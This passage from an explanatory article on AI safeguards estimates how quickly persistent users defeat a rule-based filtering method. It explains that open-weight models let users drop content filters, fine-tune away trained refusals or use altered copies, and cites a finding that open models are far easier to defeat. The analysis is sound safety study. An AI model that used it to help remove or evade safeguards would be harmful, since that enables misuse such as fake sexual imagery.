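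Participants earned only one extra dollar for succeeding, and 15 attempts take little time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 35% success rate within 15 attempts would mean about a 2.8% chance per attempt, and 94% of people would succeed within 100 attempts. This estimate is rough because real users differ in skill, but it suggests that the method delays persistent users more than it stops them. Each change to the rules took 16 to 30 minutes of processing, and the quality of unrelated pictures fell as the number of rules increased to 20.

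### Models that people run themselves

Almost all of these safeguards work only if someone other than the user controls the computer. When a company runs the model, every request passes through its servers, where it can add a filter, read the model's internal calculations, count how often an account is flagged or shut the product down. When people download an open model, they get a file of parameters and choose what other software to run with it, so they can leave out a content filter. No one else can see how often they try or make them install an update. A company also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, whereas Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 for everyone at once.

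Trained refusals and edits like those in Moderator come with the model file because they are part of the parameters. But the user can train the model further to weaken them, or find a copy that somebody else has changed, as many providers of fake sexual images on 4chan did. Wang and colleagues designed their method for cases in which an administrator controls the model, such as a parent who sets the rules on a child's phone. It would not restrict a child who could replace the model.

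Davies reports that open models were about 15 times easier to defeat than closed ones. That figure probably understates the practical difference, because someone with a model's parameters can remove a safeguard permanently instead of working around it for each request.

A business that offers an open model through its own website can protect it like any other model, by screening requests with gpt-oss-safeguard, retraining its filters and closing abusive accounts. These measures don't apply to someone who downloads the model and runs it at home. To limit misuse by that person, the developer can act only before release, either by changing what goes into the model, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, or by not releasing it.
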